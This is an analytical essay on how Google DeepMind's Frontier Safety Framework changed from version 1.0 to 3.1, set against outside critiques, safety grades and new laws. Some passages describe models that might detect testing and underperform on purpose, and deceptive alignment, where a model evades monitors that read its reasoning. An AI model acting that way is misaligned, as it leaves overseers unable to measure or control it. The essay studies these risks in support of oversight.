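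Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how Google monitors the model, and whom Google trusts with access. It also has a chapter on loss of control, a risk that version 1.0 of the framework left to future work. Google assessed the model against its CCLs and a second set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, which it added in April.

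Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. A year earlier, it had relied mainly on a handful of benchmark tasks to assess this. In the CBRN tests, it also considered whether the model could tell that it was being tested and might underperform on purpose. A model that hides its ability would stay below any alert threshold, so the early warning system depends on checking for this.

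Google's testing rule leaves it some discretion over later models. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google runs the early warning tests for the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google itself judges whether they do. It had to make that judgement again within weeks, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a further Gemini 4 model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November.

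### Outside grades

Companies other than Google are also hard to check against their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' documents and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

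The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do separately from what they write, which helps in weighing Shah's argument. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before Gemini 4. DeepMind came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, with an overall C, unchanged from the previous winter. All three received a C+ for risk assessment, which the institute judges by the tests a company has carried out, not its stated commitments. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and DeepMind a C.

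DeepMind was therefore about level with its rivals in testing but behind them in its written framework. The grades are broad averages of expert opinion, so a one-step gap means little, but the results fit both Shah's claim about practice and Stein-Perlman's complaint about the document. The institute credited DeepMind with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. It also recommended measurable thresholds, an executive risk officer and an independent audit, and found it unclear which body within the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

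### Rules from outside

When Stein-Perlman wrote his critique, Google was bound on these matters only by its own promises. By December 2025, METR's survey of company policies referred to two sets of outside rules, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must publish any material changes to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

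SB 53 would probably make it illegal to release a model the way Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the safety results following weeks later. The law also gives legal force to what a company writes in its framework, whether or not the company uses the word "commit". But it lets the developer decide most of the framework's content. If a framework calls only for "appropriate" safeguards, a court would have little more basis for judging compliance than Stein-Perlman did, and the threat of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

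The European code, which Google agreed to sign in July 2025, covers the content in more detail. Signatories define levels of risk and the conditions under which they will accept them, assess each of their most capable models before putting it on the European market, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Much of this reporting is not public, so outside critics may learn less from it than the AI Office does.

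## How the 2025 and 2026 revisions bear on the critique

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, when the Seoul signatories' policies were due. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. By then DeepMind had dealt with some of Stein-Perlman's objections, above all his complaint that it had tied no safeguard to any threshold, but on other points it had moved further from what he wanted.

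### A security level for each threshold

In version 2.0, DeepMind added a table, missing from version 1.0, that lists a recommended security level for each misuse CCL. The misuse CCLs then included AI research. DeepMind also replaced its own security scale with RAND's.

| Capability | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
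| Help with severe cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | no CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Stein-Perlman commented in February 2025 that the security levels DeepMind recommended were low, though no worse than other companies' vagueness. DeepMind now recommended RAND security level 2 for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. In version 1.0, it had matched even its lowest step above ordinary industry practice to RAND level 3.

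DeepMind's reason was that the poorly resourced attackers who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more capable group could steal the weights and leak them, and DeepMind itself wrote that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, it argued that defenders would also use AI and that stronger security would slow innovation.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the misuse levels to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The framework's examples include insider-risk teams and advanced red-teaming. Shah said in 2024 that Google already took similar measures, so the change may partly document existing practice.

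These levels are also recommendations; DeepMind uses the word "recommend", although a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the company as committing to the higher standard. DeepMind presents each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and reserves the right to adjust it. In 2024 Stein-Perlman worried that DeepMind would choose its safeguards only after a model had set off a warning. Version 3.1 allows something close to that. DeepMind wrote that it "may" determine the specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier.

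### Safety cases before release

The clearest improvement is in the conditions for releasing a model. A safety case was one of several options in version 1.0, but Google DeepMind made it the rule for every misuse CCL in version 2.0. The company develops safeguards for the dangerous capability, tests how well they hold up, and writes a safety case that accounts for how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. It makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate.

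This comes close to a commitment in Stein-Perlman's sense, because an outsider can say what would breach it, namely the general release of a model at a CCL without an approved safety case. Stein-Perlman thought the deployment section was "possibly" firmer than the rest.

Version 2.0 left a gap because DeepMind defined general availability as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google described its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and a model at a CCL might have been released under the same label before anyone approved a safety case. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended the rule to all external deployments.

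DeepMind has never set a figure for what counts as adequate safeguards. Stein-Perlman had suggested having a skilled team attack the safeguarded model. The safeguards would pass if the team failed, or if it needed so much effort that causing harm this way would be no easier than without AI. DeepMind instead lists factors to weigh, including the results of such attacks, the scale of the release and what other companies' models already offer. Google's own staff judge the safety case, and the framework does not require the company to publish it.

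Safety cases became more important during 2025. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that a company can show that a system is safe by establishing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. By August, he wrote, DeepMind and three competitors were saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so the companies could no longer argue that these models were safe because they lacked such capabilities.

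### Wording and accountability

Most of version 2.0 is no firmer than version 1.0. Stein-Perlman called the newer version "not very commitment-y" and cited four passages in which DeepMind says it intends to test its models regularly, will let its analysis of a warning "inform" a response plan, may adjust its security recommendations, and aims to share information with governments.

The disclosure provision goes further than version 1.0, in which DeepMind was only exploring whether to tell anyone. But it applies only if a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and DeepMind decides whether it does. Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework still had no accountability.

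Later versions are less specific about who might approve a response plan. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might do so. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it referred only to the "appropriate" governance function or bodies, although version 3.1 has a new section on governance. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that it would update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promised only a yearly review.

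### Testing without a timetable

Stein-Perlman had found the original plan reasonable, which was to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0 dropped both intervals. DeepMind wrote only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that showed an exceptional jump in capability.

With the old figures, anyone could work out how early a warning should come. DeepMind still wants its alert thresholds to leave enough time before the next test, but outsiders cannot check whether they do without knowing when that test is due. Stein-Perlman remarked that DeepMind did not say much about when it would test.

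In version 3.0, DeepMind tied its assessments to releases, the rule it described in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.1 narrows the conditions for reassessment. DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a more capable version only if it also believes the gain could undermine its earlier grounds for accepting the risk. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. These rules are more definite than "regularly", but a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger them. DeepMind says it also manages risk throughout development, "as appropriate".

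Version 3.1 also allows DeepMind to respond to a warning by moving the alert threshold, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This can be sensible when a test has become too easy. It also lets the company adjust an alert that it finds too sensitive, and the framework does not require it to tell anyone about the change.

### Internal use and deceptive models

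Stein-Perlman's complaint about internal deployment had more effect, though not immediately. Version 2.0 requires a safety case only for general release, so DeepMind could still have used a model in-house without one, even a model that automates AI research.

Version 2.0 added a section on "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. If a model became good enough at stealth and at understanding its own situation, DeepMind would have an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. DeepMind would then run a "control evaluation" to test whether the monitoring would catch a model trying to evade it. For models able to evade such monitoring, DeepMind offered no safeguard and said it was researching the problem.

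Stein-Perlman welcomed this section and thought no other company's policy dealt seriously with deceptive alignment. He added that the approach would work only if DeepMind ran good tests often enough. Without a timetable, it is harder to rely on DeepMind doing so.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required an approved safety case before any large-scale internal deployment of a model at one of the AI research CCLs, but it labelled the section on misaligned models "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 puts that section into effect. Once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the danger it poses, including in internal use, and add safeguards if the danger is unacceptable.

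Version 3.1 also replaces "large-scale" internal deployment with "high-risk" internal deployment, meaning uses such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. This is a better test, because a few employees could cause great damage by giving an untrustworthy model control of security software. DeepMind still requires no safety case for internal use when it comes to the misuse capabilities, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough.

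### Putting work on hold

DeepMind weakened its sentence on stopping work in version 2.0 and left it out of versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 1.0, it wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold or implement additional protocols. In version 2.0, it wrote that a response plan "may involve" a hold until adequate safeguards are ready.

DeepMind instead set out the conditions under which it considers a risk acceptable. Version 3.0 introduces them with "if, for example", which makes them illustrations. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the conditions read as requirements. Together with the approval rule, they in effect require DeepMind to hold back a model's release until its safeguards are ready.

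The revisions do much less to stop development. DeepMind says it does not need deployment mitigations for further development, which leaves security as the only condition that could halt training. The company can meet that condition by judging its existing security adequate. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute told DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

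### What DeepMind does if its rivals do less

In the introduction to version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 1.0 contains no such sentence.

DeepMind's reason was that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, one at security level 4 and the other at level 2. A competent thief will steal the less protected model, so the public faces much the same danger as if both had been at level 2. Meanwhile, the company at level 4 has paid for the extra security and probably slowed its own research, which may let the other company get ahead.

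This is a serious argument, but it is weakest for a company in the lead. If DeepMind has a capability that nobody else has, its security alone determines whether a thief can get it. Even if rivals catch up within a few months, that delay could give governments and defenders time to prepare. Each additional poorly guarded copy also gives thieves another chance, because a state that cannot get into one company may have an insider at another.

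The condition was also broader than DeepMind's argument for it, which concerned "certain mitigations". The condition covered the framework's protocols in general, including testing. A company that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities learns something useful whatever its competitors do.

OpenAI and Anthropic had comparable clauses in mid-2025, but theirs came with conditions or commitments. OpenAI would first have to confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would then have to judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. DeepMind did not commit to disclosing that it was using its exception.

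A commenter under Mowshowitz's February 2025 review of the new version asked whether the condition was compatible with the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, Google had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold, with no exception for competition. DeepMind could answer that companies set their own thresholds, and that it counts only the risk its model adds to existing risk. But if the threshold concerns the danger from the model itself, a rival's poor security does not lower that danger.

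Version 3.0 drops the words "may depend on", so testing and safety cases are not conditional on what others do. For security, however, the comparison with rivals is now part of the rules. Google DeepMind accepts the recommended level or any other level it considers adequate, for instance if it would "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". Under version 2.0, if DeepMind had stayed at level 2 because its rivals had, it would have been departing from its own recommendation, though it could have cited the "may depend on" reservation as an excuse. The same decision would follow the framework under version 3.0. That difference has mattered more since January 2026, when California began requiring developers to comply with their published frameworks.

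### One model under all four versions

The effect is clearest for the most dangerous capability on DeepMind's list, full automation of AI research. Suppose Google trains a model that can do this, and its competitors have similar models at security level 2.

| Version | Recommended security | What Google could do about security | Approval needed before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None specified, only "appropriate" | Choose a level itself | None specified |
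| 2.0 | Level 4, by the whole field | Decline to adopt level 4, citing its rivals | Safety case before general release |
| 3.0 | Level 4, by the whole field | Treat level 2 as adequate | Safety case before external or large-scale internal use |
| 3.1 | Level 4, by the whole field | Treat level 2 as adequate | Safety case before external or high-risk internal use |

Under version 3.1, Google would have to write a safety case and get it approved internally before using the model for AI research. Version 1.0 had no such requirement. But Google would not have to protect the weights any better. Google DeepMind recommends "exceptional security" for such a model because anyone who stole it and had enough computing power could quickly build far more powerful systems, which "could be catastrophic". It also emphasises that the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt this level of security.

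If Google were the first to develop such a model, there would be no similar model to match. Google would then have to reach level 4 or justify its security as adequate on other grounds, which the framework does not limit. Version 3.1 includes "mitigations already in place" as one example.

Stein-Perlman thinks that even level 4 would be too low. According to AI Lab Watch, companies should be ready to protect their weights from the most capable cyber powers' top-priority operations by the time AI massively speeds up research. That corresponds to level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as security that could plausibly thwart such operations. In a mid-2025 issue of his newsletter, excerpted in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, he called the companies' plans for levels 3 to 4 very inadequate and said the companies would probably not follow even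 those plans.

### A promise to act if others do

Stein-Perlman accepts that strong security is costly, and in February 2025 he proposed his own version of a conditional promise. Under his proposal, a developer would state that no AI company has secured its model weights and that this poses an unacceptable risk, then commit to adopting very strong security if all other developers were willing to do the same.

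This resembles DeepMind's condition, and in both cases the company need not act if its rivals refuse. If they agree, however, a company that had made Stein-Perlman's promise would have to strengthen its security or break its word. DeepMind would only have lost one reason not to strengthen its security, because it wrote that adoption may depend on the others but did not promise to follow them.

The difference between the two wordings grows when every developer uses the same one. If five developers each promise to adopt level 4 provided the other four are willing, each promise meets the condition in the others, and all five have to act. If all five instead reserve the right to hold back until the others move, they can stay at level 2 indefinitely, because each can truthfully say that the other four haven't moved.

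Stein-Perlman's proposal would need some way for companies to check one another's security, since a developer could agree to it and then secretly fall short. DeepMind has helped by naming the security level it thinks the whole field should reach, but it has not said that it would reach that level if the other companies did.

### Stein-Perlman's wider judgement in 2025

In the week of the Paris summit, Stein-Perlman called responsible scaling policies as a group "mostly toothless". He described a "maximally lazy" policy, written to look like a real one without changing what the company does. Its thresholds would be vague or extremely high, its tests unspecified or poor, and its response little more than a promise to make the model safe. He thought the new policies from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon were basically like this. He considered DeepMind's slightly better in places and credited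 the company with "almost-decent" tests in the past, but he still did not regard the framework as a commitment.

That spring he responded warmly to a DeepMind paper on technical safety, though he had read mainly the extended abstract. He wrote that the company's main problem was getting its leaders to accept "moderately costly things", more than a shortage of good plans from the safety team. He later added that he thought the same of Anthropic. If he is right, better drafting alone would not have fixed the framework. The text partly supports his view, since DeepMind repeatedly cites harm to innovation as a reason for not recommending stronger security.

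His scorecard supports the same conclusion. AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 21 per cent overall in July 2025, and about three quarters of that came from risk assessment and support for safety research. DeepMind scored 8 per cent for preventing harm from scheming models and 5 per cent for preparing extreme security, both the highest marks among the seven companies. It scored 4 per cent for preventing misuse. The weights and many of the scores are his own judgements, and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

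Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, the month DeepMind published version 3.0, so the July scores don't reflect the safety cases for internal use or the rule that lets DeepMind match its rivals' security. He said he might return to the site or hand it to someone else.
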